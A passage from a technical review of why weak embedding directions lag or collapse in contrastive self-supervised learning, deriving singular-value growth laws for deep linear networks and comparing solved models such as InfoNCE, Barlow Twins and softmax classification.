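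The embedding depends on the end-to-end singular value $s = \sigma_1 \sigma_2$, and the product rule gives $ds/dt = x\,s\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)$. In balanced layers both squares equal $s$, so

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2x s^2$$

A direction ten times weaker therefore grows a hundred times more slowly in absolute terms and ten times more slowly relative to its size. For two directions $a$ and $b$ with the same $x$, the logarithm of the ratio $s_a/s_b$ grows at the rate $2x(s_a - s_b)$, so any initial gap widens, and does so faster as the stronger direction grows. If the layers are unbalanced, $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$ exceeds $2s$, and the smallest directions grow more nearly in proportion to their size.

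If $x$ differs between directions, the relative growth rate is $2xs$, so a larger $x$ can offset a smaller $s$. A direction that starts ten times weaker has the same relative growth rate at first only if the growth matrix $X$ is ten times stronger along it. The directions may also turn during training. Arora and colleagues proved that the singular vectors of the product can stop turning only when they match those of the gradient. For the gradient $-WX$, this means that the input directions are eigenvectors of $X$ and each $x$ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

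The argument extends to $L$ balanced layers. Each layer then has the singular value $\sigma = s^{1/L}$ along a given direction, and its gradient passes through the other $L - 1$ layers, so $d\sigma/dt = \sigma^{L-1} \cdot s\,x$. Since $s = \sigma^L$,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = L\,\sigma^{L-1}\,\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = L\,x\,s^{3 - 2/L}$$

Setting $L = 1$ recovers $ds/dt = xs$, and $L = 2$ gives $2xs^2$. As the number of layers grows, the exponent approaches 3.

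The formula also follows from the general theorem of Arora and colleagues. They showed that using $L$ balanced layers instead of a single matrix, with the same loss, multiplies the rate at which each singular value $s$ changes by $L s^{2-2/L}$. The contrastive gradient adds one more factor of $s$ because it is proportional to $W$.

The extra factor of $s$ distinguishes the contrastive model from the earlier supervised one. For two balanced layers, Saxe and colleagues obtained, in the present notation and with time rescaled, $ds/dt = 2s(s^* - s)$, where $s^*$ is the strength of the corresponding pattern in the training data. While $s$ is small, this is close to $2s^* s$, so $s$ grows at a rate proportional to its size. A supervised network with two layers therefore starts out like a contrastive network with one. At every depth, the exponent of $s$ in the growth rate at small $s$ is one higher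 in the contrastive case. In the supervised model, each direction also stops growing at its own target $s^*$, but the contrastive model has no target when $X$ is constant.

### A worked example

Take two balanced layers with $x = 1$ in every direction, one direction starting at $s = 0.1$ and another at $s = 0.01$. The equation $ds/dt = 2xs^2$ is easiest to solve for the reciprocal $1/s$, which falls at the constant rate $2x$:

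$$\frac{1}{s(t)} = \frac{1}{s(0)} - 2xt$$

The reciprocals of the singular values start at 10 and 100, and both fall by 2 per unit of time. At $t = 2.5$ they are 5 and 95, so the singular values are 0.2 and 0.0105. At $t = 4$ the singular values are 0.5 and 0.0109. At $t = 4.5$ the strong direction reaches 1.0, ten times its starting value, while the weak one has grown by only about a tenth, to 0.011.

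A single layer with the same starting values brings its strong direction to 1.0 at $t = 2.3$, and by then the weak direction has reached 0.1. More layers widen the gap further, though most of the effect appears with the second:

| Layers | Growth law for $x = 1$ | Time at which the strong direction reaches 1.0 | Weak direction at that time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s$ | 2.3 | 0.1000 | 10 |
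| 2 | $2s^2$ | 4.5 | 0.0110 | 91 |
| 3 | $3s^{7/3}$ | 5.1 | 0.0103 | 97 |
| 4 | $4s^{5/2}$ | 5.1 | 0.0102 | 98 |

The ratio in this comparison could not exceed 100, because it would equal 100 if the weak direction did not grow at all.

When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the variance of the embeddings is proportional to $s^2$, so the gap between the two directions is wider in variance than in $s$. The ratio of the two variances starts at 100 and stays there in a one-layer network, but rises to about 8,300 with two layers. RankMe for the two directions starts at 1.36 and stays there in the one-layer network, but falls to 1.06 in the two-layer network.

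Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), a summary of the research for general readers, states that small initial singular values evolve "exponentially more slowly than others". The equations support a weaker claim, that the weak direction's relative growth rate is lower in proportion to its size. The gap becomes large because the strong direction accelerates. Arora and colleagues proved that in equations of this kind, a singular value that starts above zero stays above zero, and one that starts at zero stays there. Jing and colleagues' conclusion that the covariance of the embeddings becomes low-rank should therefore mean that some variances become negligible relative to others.

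### From lagging to stalling

With $x$ held at 1, the weak direction keeps growing, and it grows faster as it gets larger. By its equation alone, it reaches 1.0 at $t = 49.5$, eleven times later than the strong direction. A direction that is only late could in principle catch up with enough training. It stalls only if the growth matrix shrinks before the direction has had time to grow.

As in the single-layer model, $X$ shrinks once inputs lie far from their negatives. Jing and colleagues say only that the smallest singular values grow more slowly. They do not prove that the shrinking of $X$ stalls the weak directions, so the argument here is an inference from their equations. Suppose an input's two views match exactly, and its single negative differs from it by 2 along both the strong and the weak direction. When the strong direction has $s = 0.1$, the softmax weight on the negative is 0.495,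 close to its maximum of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.119 at $s = 1$ and 0.0003 at $s = 2$. By then the strong direction alone has separated the pair, so separating it further would barely reduce the loss, and the gradient that would have enlarged the weak direction disappears too.

The same happens in a larger batch once every negative is far away. Tian notes that InfoNCE gives less weight to well-separated inputs in this way.

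In the solution for $1/s$, the two reciprocals fall by equal amounts even if $x$ changes over time, as long as $x$ is the same for both directions. The difference between them therefore stays at $100 - 10 = 90$. Since the strong direction's reciprocal is always above zero, the weak direction's reciprocal is always above 90, and the weak direction's $s$ can never exceed $1/90$, or about 0.0111, however long training lasts. To reach 1.0, it would need an accumulated $x$ of 49.5, while the strong direction needed only 4.5.

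This ceiling assumes that both directions have the same $x$, but the softmax weights may make $x$ larger for the weak one. In the single-layer example of A, B and C, only the weak direction separates A from B. Once C is far away, A and B each put a weight of nearly one half on the other. $X$ then stays near 1 along the weak axis while it shrinks along the strong one, so the weak direction grows late but does not stall. A stall is more likely when the strong directions can separate every pair of inputs, as they probably can if the data vary continuously along several of them.

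Tian shows that if the denominator of the loss leaves out the positive pair, the weights on the negatives always add up to 1. They still shift towards the closest pairs, but their total does not fall, so the simplest version of the saturation argument no longer applies.

Normalised embeddings create a similar difficulty. Cosine similarity cannot go below −1, so a network cannot move negatives arbitrarily far away. Suppose a SimCLR network matches every positive pair perfectly and places all 16,382 negatives at right angles to that pair. The negatives still receive 99.95% of the softmax weight at a temperature of 0.5, and 43% at 0.1. Training must then slow down for another reason, such as a balance between attraction and repulsion.

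Two later analyses examine when the InfoNCE gradient becomes small, but neither shows that it becomes small along weak directions before they have grown. *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) derives the expected gradient for a pair of features and finds that it vanishes at a finite matching probability, which depends on how often the pair occurs as a positive or a negative and on the number of negatives. Growth could therefore end before the negatives are far apart. *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds the squared size of the gradient in terms of alignment, temperature and the spectrum of the batch, and proposes the softmax error as a warning sign of collapse.

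### Gaps in the alignment proof

The growth law assumes aligned layers, and the proof of alignment has a weak step. Jing and colleagues show that the size of the weights always increases and infer that it becomes infinite. But a quantity can increase forever and still level off. For balanced layers, the solution with a changing $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{s(t)} = \frac{1}{s(0)} - 2\int_0^t x(t')\,dt'$$

so $s$ becomes infinite only if the accumulated $x$ reaches $1/(2s(0))$. If $X$ decays quickly enough, the weights converge to finite values, $C$ never becomes negligible, and the proof no longer yields alignment.

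The argument still fails if $X$ is constant. In the worked example, the strong direction becomes infinite at $t = 5$, so the solution ends there and has no infinite-time limit. The same happens in balanced layers whenever $x$ stays above some fixed positive value. The theorem applies only if $X$ decays, but slowly enough for the weights to keep growing. This condition may hold for a finite set of inputs whose views never overlap, because the loss keeps falling as the embeddings spread. It does not hold in the Gaussian model of Ziyin and colleagues, where the loss has its minimum at finite weights.

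Even unbounded growth would support the proof of alignment most along the strong directions. $C$ becomes negligible compared with the weights along directions that have grown a lot, but a weak direction may still be about as large as $C$. In the worked example, the weak direction has grown only 11% by the time the strong one becomes infinite. If a network starts with two weak hidden directions misaligned by 45 degrees, the conservation law does not force them to align while both stay small. The proof is therefore weakest for the directions whose slow growth it should help explain.

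The condition that the singular values be distinct is less serious. When two singular values of a layer are equal, the decomposition can use any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their singular vectors, so the individual columns of $U_1$ and $V_2$ need not match. Jing and colleagues expect the alignment matrix of a randomly initialised network to be made of blocks, each covering a group of nearly equal singular values. Groups of similar strength in the two layers can then align, which is enough for strong and weak groups to grow at different rates.

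Layers that are aligned at one moment also may not stay aligned. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove this for supervised networks with a squared loss. When the layers are aligned, their shared hidden directions are eigenvectors of the conserved matrix $C$. If $C$ has distinct eigenvalues, those directions cannot turn while the layers stay aligned. Training generally has to turn them, so the layers lose their alignment. The same reasoning would apply to the contrastive loss whenever training turns the hidden directions, since the conservation law does not depend on the loss. The separate equations for each singular value are therefore approximate unless the starting weights have a special structure.

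### What later work repairs

Wendin and Altafini also show that the problem does not arise if the layers start exactly balanced. In that case $W_1 W_1^T$ equals $W_2^T W_2$ throughout training, so one can choose decompositions with $U_1 = V_2$ at every moment, without assuming unbounded growth or distinct singular values. They study supervised networks, but this part of the result uses only algebra and the conservation law, so it carries over to contrastive learning. It justifies $ds/dt = 2xs^2$ for exactly balanced layers, even when $X$ changes.

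The layers also stay aligned without balance if $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, because $W_1 W_1^T$ and $W_2^T W_2$ then differ by the same amount in every direction and have the same eigenvectors. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) start this way in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. They set the second layer to zero, give the first random perpendicular directions of equal small size, and train on a supervised task whose inputs vary equally in all directions.

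Their main result concerns a different kind of alignment, between the singular directions of the whole network and those of the data. In the limit of small initial weights, these directions line up within a fixed time while the singular values and the loss barely change. The singular values emerge later, the largest first, after a time that grows logarithmically as the initial weights are made smaller. In simulations with 500 input dimensions, averaged over ten runs, the alignment curves followed the theoretical limit. Alignment can therefore occur while the weights are still tiny, whereas Jing and colleagues relied on infinite weights.

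However, the result does not transfer directly to the contrastive model. If $W_2 = 0$, every embedding is zero. Both contrastive gradients contain $W_2$ as a factor, so neither layer would ever change. In the supervised task, the target supplies a gradient even when the network's output is zero.

Balanced contrastive layers do not have a separate early alignment phase either, at least while $X$ stays constant. Making the end-to-end weights ten times smaller makes both their turning and their relative growth ten times slower, so small initial weights give the network no extra time to align before it grows.

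*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) also reports early alignment in nonlinear networks, including networks with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, and a larger image network trained with the Adam optimiser. It measures the overlap between the labels and the network's kernel, a matrix that describes how training on one input changes the output for another. This overlap rose early in training and levelled off before the loss fell, although the effect was weaker when the input variances were unequal. This is again alignment with a supervised target, and it doesn't show whether adjacent layers align.

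*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether neighbouring layers have matching singular vectors, as exact balance requires, in larger networks, including a recurrent network and a Transformer. The singular vectors did not match at the start of training. The strongest directions then became slightly aligned, but this alignment faded as training went on. In the Transformer, alignment was most visible between the query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them. These experiments did not test contrastive learning, but they suggest that the balanced linear model is at best a rough guide to the strongest directions of a practical network.

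### Normalisation, weight decay and momentum

The two-layer model also leaves out parts of ordinary contrastive training, including normalisation, which rescales each embedding to length 1. Normalisation removes the growth that the alignment proof relies on. If a layer's output is normalised, multiplying that layer by a constant does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component that lengthens or shortens the layer's weights. Tian proved that the sum of the squared weights then stays constant under gradient flow.

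With the total fixed, a direction that would grow more slowly than average in the unconstrained model shrinks instead. In Tian's linear networks with fixed softmax weights, training concentrates everything on the strongest direction of $X$, and adjacent layers align exactly at almost every local optimum. In a run with five layers, the largest singular values went to 1 and the second largest decayed to 0. This collapse is stronger than the lag in the unconstrained model, and it occurs with finite weights.

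Weight decay adds a term $-\gamma W$ to the growth of each layer, where $\gamma$ sets its strength. Wendin and Altafini include this term in their supervised equations. Adding it to the contrastive model with balanced layers gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\,(xs - \gamma)$$

Singular values above the threshold $s = \gamma/x$ grow, and those below it decay. With $x = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a singular value that starts at 0.1 grows and one that starts at 0.01 decays towards zero. A single layer has no such threshold because its equation is $ds/dt = s(x - \gamma)$, so directions with the same $x$ all grow or all decay.

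The threshold rises over time because $x$ falls as training separates the negatives, so weight decay could eliminate directions that would otherwise only lag behind. Weight decay also shrinks the conserved matrix $C$ by the factor $e^{-2\gamma t}$, which brings the layers closer to balance without requiring the weights to grow. SimCLR's weight decay is so small that both effects may take longer than a training run.

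Momentum affects an earlier step of the derivation. The two rates of change cancel only because both layers respond to the same gradient at the same moment. With momentum, each update also includes gradients from earlier weights, so $C$ is no longer exactly constant. LARS also stops the layers from changing at matching rates, because it gives each layer its own step size. In both cases, each layer's gradient still passes through the other layer, but $2xs^2$ is no longer the exact growth rate.

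## Other solved models: whether weak directions are stuck or only late

A weak direction grows slowly in the two-layer contrastive model. It may be late, reaching a useful strength with enough training, or stuck, with its share of the total staying negligible however long training lasts. The stall described for the two-layer model was an inference that depended on the strong directions using up the gradient. The solutions of several related models show when each outcome occurs.

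### A target for every direction

Barlow Twins is a training method without negative pairs. It computes the correlations between the output coordinates of one view and those of the other, and it penalises the distance between this table of correlations and the identity matrix. Matching coordinates should agree across the two views, and different coordinates should carry different information. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a simplified version for a single weight matrix $W$:

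$$L = \|W\Gamma W^T - I\|_F^2, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i x_i'^T + x_i' x_i^T\right)$$

The norm is the sum of the squared entries. The matrix $\Gamma$ measures how the two views of an input vary together. If the noise in the two views is independent, it averages out and $\Gamma$ is the covariance of the clean data. Let $\gamma$ be the eigenvalue of $\Gamma$ along one direction (in the two-layer equations, $\gamma$ stood for weight decay).

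Suppose the input directions of $W$ start as eigenvectors of $\Gamma$. They then stay fixed, and each singular value follows its own equation:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 4(1 - \gamma s^2)\,\gamma s$$

While $s$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and $s$ grows exponentially, as in a one-layer contrastive network with a constant growth matrix. Growth stops when $\gamma s^2$ reaches 1. The full solution is

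$$s(t) = \frac{e^{4\gamma t}}{\sqrt{s(0)^{-2} + (e^{8\gamma t} - 1)\gamma}}$$

For positive $\gamma$, the singular value ends at $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, whatever its starting value. It ends at 3.16 when $\gamma = 0.1$ and at 1 when $\gamma = 1$. The larger weight offsets the weaker signal, so both directions contribute equally to the correlation table. For negative $\gamma$, the singular value decays to zero.

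From a small start, $\gamma s^2$ reaches half its final value at about

$$\tau = \frac{-\log(s(0)^2\gamma)}{8\gamma}$$

| $\gamma$ | Starting value $s(0)$ | Learning time $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14.4 |

In the Barlow Twins model, a tenfold smaller starting value adds 0.58 to the learning time, while a tenfold weaker signal adds more than 13. The starting value has little effect because the learning time depends on it only logarithmically. In the two-layer contrastive law with constant $x$, a tenfold smaller starting value made the learning time eleven times longer. Weak directions in the Barlow Twins model are therefore late, mostly because the data vary little along them.

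Once a direction starts to rise, $\gamma s^2$ takes a time of $0.55/\gamma$ to go from 10% to 90% of its final value, whatever its initial value. Smaller initial weights delay the rise without slowing it, so directions rise one by one and the loss falls in steps. Simon and colleagues simulated this with two random crops of each of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 10 outputs and initial weights of about $10^{-7}$. The loss began near 10 and dropped by about 1 as each direction rose, at the predicted times. They also saw steps in deep image networks.

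The steps do not require a deep network. Flipping the sign of every embedding leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero at $W = 0$ and small weights start with a small gradient. Simon and colleagues compare this to spontaneous symmetry breaking in physics, where a system balanced between two equivalent states falls into one of them. In ordinary one-layer regression, the target fixes the sign, so every direction has a nonzero gradient from the start. A supervised linear network therefore needs a second layer for its small singular values to grow in proportion to their size.

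Simon and colleagues also analyze small random starting weights, but they derive their result informally rather than prove it. The directions with the largest $\gamma$ grow fastest, and each later direction can grow only in the part of the output space that earlier ones left free. If the network has $d$ outputs and the data vary in more than $d$ directions, the $d$ strongest fill the output and the loss reaches zero. The next direction then gets no gradient, even if its $\gamma$ is positive and only slightly smaller, so it is permanently stuck. The embedding loses this information because it has only $d$ dimensions, and it uses all of them, so this is not dimensional collapse.

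### Collapsed saddles and collapsed minima

InfoNCE does not explicitly set a target for each direction. Ziyin and colleagues derived one by expanding the loss around $W = 0$, which gave the formula for the noisy directions of a one-layer network. The same expansion shows whether a collapsed network is at a stable point or only near a point that training will eventually leave.

For Gaussian data and noise, and for several common losses, they write the expansion as

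$$L \approx -\mathrm{tr}(WBW^T) + \mathrm{tr}\big((W\Sigma W^T)^2\big)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the augmented inputs and $B$ depends on the loss. When all these matrices share their principal directions, each direction contributes $-bs^2 + (a+c)^2 s^4$. Here $b$ is the eigenvalue of $B$, $a$ is the variance of the data and $c$ is the variance of the noise. If $b$ is positive, $s = 0$ is the top of a small hill and the loss falls on either side of it. If $b$ is zero or negative, $s = 0$ is the lowest point.

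The gradient is zero whenever some directions are at zero and the others are at their targets, so collapsed stationary points always exist. If $b$ is positive in one of the zeroed directions, the point is a saddle, where the loss falls along some directions and rises along others. Ziyin and colleagues prove that at every local minimum, the rank of $W$ is the number of positive eigenvalues of $B$, or the number of rows or columns of $W$ if that is smaller. If $b$ is negative in a direction, that direction is zero at every stationary point, and no choice of starting weights or optimiser can change this.

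For plain InfoNCE, $b = a$, so every direction along which the data vary survives at every local minimum. Several changes to the training can make $b$ negative:

- **A smaller positive term in the denominator.** If a factor $\alpha$ multiplies this term, $b$ becomes $a - (1-\alpha)c/N$ for $N$ inputs. With $\alpha = 0$ and 1,000 inputs, the noise variance has to be 1,000 times the data variance before a direction collapses. Ziyin and colleagues call this version SimCLR's loss, but the SimCLR loss of Chen and colleagues keeps the positive term.
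- **Weaker repulsion.** If the repulsive part of the loss counts only half as much, a direction collapses once its noise variance matches its data variance.
- **Weight decay.** Its strength subtracts directly from $b$, so the directions with the least data variance vanish first.

Normalisation instead makes directions compete for a fixed total. Adding a constant vector to the output increases this competition, because the constant alone can supply the required length. In the model, with very weak augmentation and an average squared length of 1, at most two directions avoid collapse.

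### What the landscape implies for slow growth

If a collapsed point is a saddle, gradient flow from a generic start eventually moves away from it. But the time needed depends on how flat the loss is there. Near zero, the plain InfoNCE loss along one direction is $-as^2$, so a single layer follows $ds/dt = 2as$. With two balanced layers, the same loss becomes $-a\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2$, which is much flatter around zero, and the end-to-end singular value follows $ds/dt = 4as^2$. For $a = 1$:

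| Growth of $s$ | One layer | Two balanced layers |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.15 | 22.5 |
| From 0.001 to 0.1 | 2.30 | 247.5 |

The second layer makes the delay inversely proportional to the starting value instead of logarithmic, but it doesn't create a new collapsed minimum. When the layers are balanced and as wide as the embedding, small changes to both can produce any small change in their product, so any small step that lowers the loss with one layer can also be taken with two.

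This limits the claim that training dynamics cause collapse. In the Gaussian model, slow growth can leave a network nearly collapsed when training ends, but it cannot make the collapse permanent. Ziyin and colleagues leave open whether other features of the dynamics could. For example, a large learning rate with small batches can sometimes drive training towards a saddle that gradient flow would leave. They also note that the learning time approaches infinity as $b$ approaches zero. A direction with a tiny positive $b$ looks the same as a collapsed one in any run of practical length.

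In the Gaussian model, weak directions also avoid the stall that can occur when strong directions separate every pair of inputs. Suppose the coordinates are independent, the negatives are unlimited, and $W$ stretches the inputs along the coordinate axes. The average over negatives in InfoNCE is then a product with one factor per direction. Its logarithm is a sum, so the gradient on one direction does not depend on the size of the others. However far the strong directions spread the embeddings, some negatives still lie close to the input along all of them, and only the weak direction can separate those pairs. With a limited set of negatives, no such pairs remain once the strong directions spread the embeddings far enough.

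### A loss without a limit

Esser, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Representation Learning Dynamics of Self-Supervised Models*, reach a much more pessimistic result with a simpler loss. For an input $x_i$ with embedding $u(x_i)$, one positive $x_i^+$ and one negative $x_i^-$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i u(x_i)^T\big(u(x_i^-) - u(x_i^+)\big)$$

Esser and colleagues study a loss with no softmax and no fourth-order term. In supervised learning, each output coordinate has its own label to fit. Without labels, every output coordinate of a linear network follows the same differential equation. They conclude that all coordinates have the same end points and that the output collapses to one dimension.

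The conclusion needs an extra condition, because coordinates that obey the same equation start from different random weights and can still differ. For a linear network, the equation is the one-layer growth law with a constant $X$, so the share of every direction tends to zero except those with the largest eigenvalue. The weights also grow without limit, so they have no end point, and unconstrained training diverged in the paper's experiment on a two-dimensional dataset. Weak directions with positive eigenvalues keep growing in this model, but they are stuck relative to the strongest directions.

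Esser and colleagues expect InfoNCE to behave the same way because a simplified form of it resembles their loss. They make an exception for the spectral contrastive loss, which links the output coordinates by squaring the similarities of negative pairs. But InfoNCE links them too, through the fourth-order term in the expansion by Ziyin and colleagues. That term penalises outputs that duplicate one another and gives each direction a finite target. Esser and colleagues' argument therefore applies to InfoNCE only while the weights are small.

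Their results on constraints are more useful because they show which limits on the weights prevent collapse. Consider two directions with the loss $-s_1^2 - 0.5s_2^2$. If $s_1^2 + s_2^2 \leq 1$, putting everything on the first direction gives a loss of −1, while sharing equally gives −0.75, so the weak direction disappears. If instead each singular value can be at most 1, both can reach 1, and the loss is −1.5. Esser and colleagues prove the corresponding results for two-layer linear networks. Limiting the sum of squared weights in each layer still allows a one-dimensional optimum, whereas limiting each layer's largest singular value, or requiring the weights to be orthogonal, avoids collapse.

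Normalising embeddings to length 1 resembles the first kind of limit, but the fourth-order term weakens the competition between directions. As a result, only directions that fall too far below average collapse in the normalised model of Ziyin and colleagues.

### Depth and the softmax loss

Unlike the simpler losses, a softmax loss saturates, meaning that its gradient almost vanishes once the classifier classifies every example confidently. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis studied this loss in linear networks without weight decay in two papers. They treat the features of each training example as free variables, which is equivalent to using a linear network whose inputs are all perpendicular to one another. They also build the initial weights from Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of +1 and −1 with perpendicular rows. The singular vectors then stay fixed throughout training, and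 only the singular values change. The method requires the number of classes $K$ to be a power of two.

Let $m$ be a singular value of the matrix of class scores, and let $n$ be the number of trained matrices, including the free features. With balanced matrices and rescaled units, the equation for small $m$ is

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx m^{2-2/n}(1 - m)$$

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) uses this result to explain when strong and weak modes converge or diverge. With two matrices, the relative growth rate is $1 - m$, so a weak mode grows slightly faster relative to its size than a strong one, and the two converge. With three, the relative rate is $m^{1/3}(1-m)$. A mode at $m = 0.01$ then grows by about 21% of its size per unit of time and a mode at $m = 0.001$ by about 10%, so the gap widens.

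For two matrices, *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that all modes that start above zero eventually become equal in relative size, while a mode that starts at exactly zero stays there. Equality can take extremely long because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow. In one example with eight classes, four modes started at 1 and three at 0.001. After a brief initial fall, the distance from equality rose for the rest of the run. A finite run may therefore give no sign that weak modes will catch up, even though the theorem guarantees that they eventually do. With a squared loss, the minimum lies at finite weights and this slowdown does not occur.

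With three or more matrices, the weak modes can be stuck. In the 2026 paper, the solution with equal modes is unstable until their average size exceeds $(n-2)/n$ in the model's units, where $n$ is the number of matrices. This threshold is a third for three matrices and a half for four. Above it the equal solution becomes stable, but low-rank solutions are stable too, and which one the network reaches depends on the start of training. In a run with three matrices and 16 classes, the modes began uneven and tiny. The larger ones grew faster while all were still small, and the shares of many others went to zero.

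The path of training is only part of the reason for the low-rank outcome. For the same weight sizes, a product of several matrices gives larger scores if it uses fewer directions, because each direction then has a larger singular value in every matrix, and these values multiply. With ten classes and four matrices, the score matrix from the solution that uses all nine available directions is only 19% as large as the one from a solution that uses three equally. Once every example is classified correctly, larger scores mean a lower loss. Garrod and colleagues prove that, for a given weight size, the full-rank solution is not the best way to separate the classes when there are three matrices and at least six classes, or four or more matrices and at least four classes. It remains a local optimum.

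Width has the opposite effect from depth. In a very wide network with small random weights, the modes start growing at nearly equal rates, so there is little difference between them to amplify. Garrod and colleagues tested both predictions by placing a stack of ReLU layers on top of a ResNet-20 image classifier. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, deeper stacks lowered the effective rank of the average class scores and wider ones generally raised it. The effect of depth was stronger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

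### A contrastive case of the softmax model

Neither paper studies contrastive learning, but their equations cover one special case of it. In this case, a batch contains $K$ orthogonal inputs of equal length, the two views of each input are identical, and the weights start in the Hadamard pattern. All embeddings then have the same length, so the InfoNCE loss of Jing and colleagues becomes a softmax loss with scores $z_i \cdot z_j$.

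Each score is the inner product of the network's outputs for two inputs, so every weight matrix appears twice in the score matrix. A one-layer contrastive network therefore behaves like a classifier with two matrices, and a two-layer one like a classifier with four. The singular values of the score matrix are $m = s^2$, so $ds/dt = xs$ becomes $dm/dt = 2xm$, and $ds/dt = 2xs^2$ becomes $dm/dt = 4xm^{3/2}$. The exponents of $m$, 1 and 3/2, match those for classifiers with two and four matrices.

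In this case, a one-layer contrastive network eventually gives equal strength to every direction that starts above zero, so its weak directions are only late. A two-layer network can settle into a low-rank solution, which leaves its weak directions stuck. This supports the stall inferred for the two-layer model, at least for a small, fixed set of inputs. In the two-layer Gaussian model with unlimited negatives, however, weak directions are only late. Practical training lies between these two settings, because each image comes with many views and the negatives change from batch to batch.

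### Comparison by loss, depth and normalisation

Depth matters most when the layers start balanced. If the first layer is instead stronger than the second by the same fixed amount in every hidden direction, so that $W_1W_1^T - W_2^TW_2 = \kappa I$ with $\kappa > 0$, the singular values of $W_1$ can never fall below $\sqrt{\kappa}$. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a two-layer linear network with a squared loss. The same lower bound holds under a contrastive loss without weight decay, because it follows from the conservation law alone.

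In the table, "permanent" means that a direction vanishes or its share tends to zero, and "delay" means that it eventually reaches a lasting share.

| Loss and setting | Layers | Limit on size | Weak directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, noise on one view only and stronger than the data (Jing and colleagues) | 1 | None | Permanent collapse |
| InfoNCE, Gaussian data, noise on every view (Ziyin and colleagues) | 1 | None | Short delay, then a finite target |
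| The same loss | 2, balanced | None | Long delay, inversely proportional to the start |
| InfoNCE, fixed inputs at right angles, identical views | 1 | None | Delay, possibly extremely long |
| The same loss | 2, balanced | None | Permanent collapse from some starts |
| InfoNCE, Gaussian data (Ziyin and colleagues) | 1 | Normalised embeddings | Permanent collapse if too far below average |
| Contrastive loss with fixed softmax weights (Tian) | 2 or more | Normalised weights | Permanent collapse onto the strongest direction |
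| Simplified Barlow Twins (Simon and colleagues) | 1 | None | Delay, set mainly by the signal $\gamma$ |
| Loss without a fourth-order term (Esser and colleagues) | 1 | None | Permanent collapse, except for ties |
| The same loss | 2 | Sum of squared weights | One-dimensional optimum |
| The same loss | 2 | Each singular value | Neither |
| Softmax classification (Garrod and colleagues, 2025) | 2 | None | Delay, possibly extremely long |
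| Softmax classification (Garrod and colleagues, 2026) | 3 or more | None | Permanent collapse from some starts |
| Squared loss, stronger first layer (Demirel and colleagues) | 2 | None | Neither, in the first layer |

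## Simulations and optimiser tests of the growth law

In the solved models, weak directions in a balanced two-layer contrastive network grow slowly, and whether they ever catch up with the strong ones depends on the data and the negatives. Simulations can test whether singular values follow the growth law $ds/dt = 2xs^2$. A stricter test is to change something the law depends on, such as the balance between the layers or the optimiser's update rule, and check whether the gap between strong and weak directions changes by the amount the law predicts.

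### The 16-by-16 simulations

Jing and colleagues trained a linear network with two 16-by-16 weight matrices on their contrastive loss, starting from matrices with distinct singular values, as the alignment proof requires. After training, the alignment matrix $V_2^T U_1$ was close to the identity in absolute value, so each output direction of the first layer matched one input direction of the second. During training, the lowest few singular values of both weight matrices and of the embedding covariance stayed far below the rest.

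They then varied the number of layers, again with 16-by-16 matrices. A single layer showed no collapse, and deeper networks had more singular values near zero. Adding a ReLU between the layers gave a similar result.

The alignment result is the most informative of these, because the proof of alignment relies on weights that grow without bound, whereas the layers in the simulation aligned while the weights were finite. The other results mostly check the derivation. The toy network meets the theory's main assumptions, with no normalisation, momentum or weight decay, so its singular values should follow the equations if the algebra and approximations are sound. Agreement does not show that a ResNet trained with SimCLR collapses for the same reason. Manna and colleagues similarly describe this investigation of the causes as "limited to toy examples".

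The effect of depth may also come partly from initialisation, because a product of several random matrices has a more uneven spectrum than a single random matrix. If the layers start as independent 16-by-16 Gaussian matrices, each further layer multiplies the typical ratio between the largest and smallest singular values by about 7, once there are several layers. A deeper network could therefore end with more singular values near zero even if training enlarged all of them in proportion. Comparing each final spectrum with its starting spectrum would separate the effect of initialisation from that of training.

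A finite run also cannot show whether the smallest singular values are stuck or will grow later, as they would if $x$ stayed constant.

### Unbalanced layers

The growth law $2xs^2$ holds for balanced layers. Suppose instead that $\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2 = \kappa$ in every direction. Gradient flow conserves this difference, and since $(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)^2 = \kappa^2 + 4s^2$, the general equation $ds/dt = x\,s\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)$ becomes

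$$\frac{ds}{dt} = x\,s\sqrt{\kappa^2 + 4s^2}$$

While $s$ is much smaller than $|\kappa|/2$, the square root is close to $|\kappa|$, so $s$ grows exponentially at rate $|\kappa|x$. Directions with the same $x$ share this rate, so the ratios between their singular values stay fixed, as in a one-layer network. The stronger layer has a singular value of about $\sqrt{|\kappa|}$ in every weak direction and barely changes, so in effect only the weaker layer learns. Once $s$ is well above $|\kappa|/2$, the growth law returns to $2xs^2$ and the ratios start to widen.

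For constant $x$ and positive $\kappa$, the solution is

$$\operatorname{arsinh}\frac{\kappa}{2s(t)} = \operatorname{arsinh}\frac{\kappa}{2s(0)} - \kappa x t$$

The table applies it to the earlier example, in which one direction starts at $s = 0.1$ and the other at $s = 0.01$, with $x = 1$ for both.

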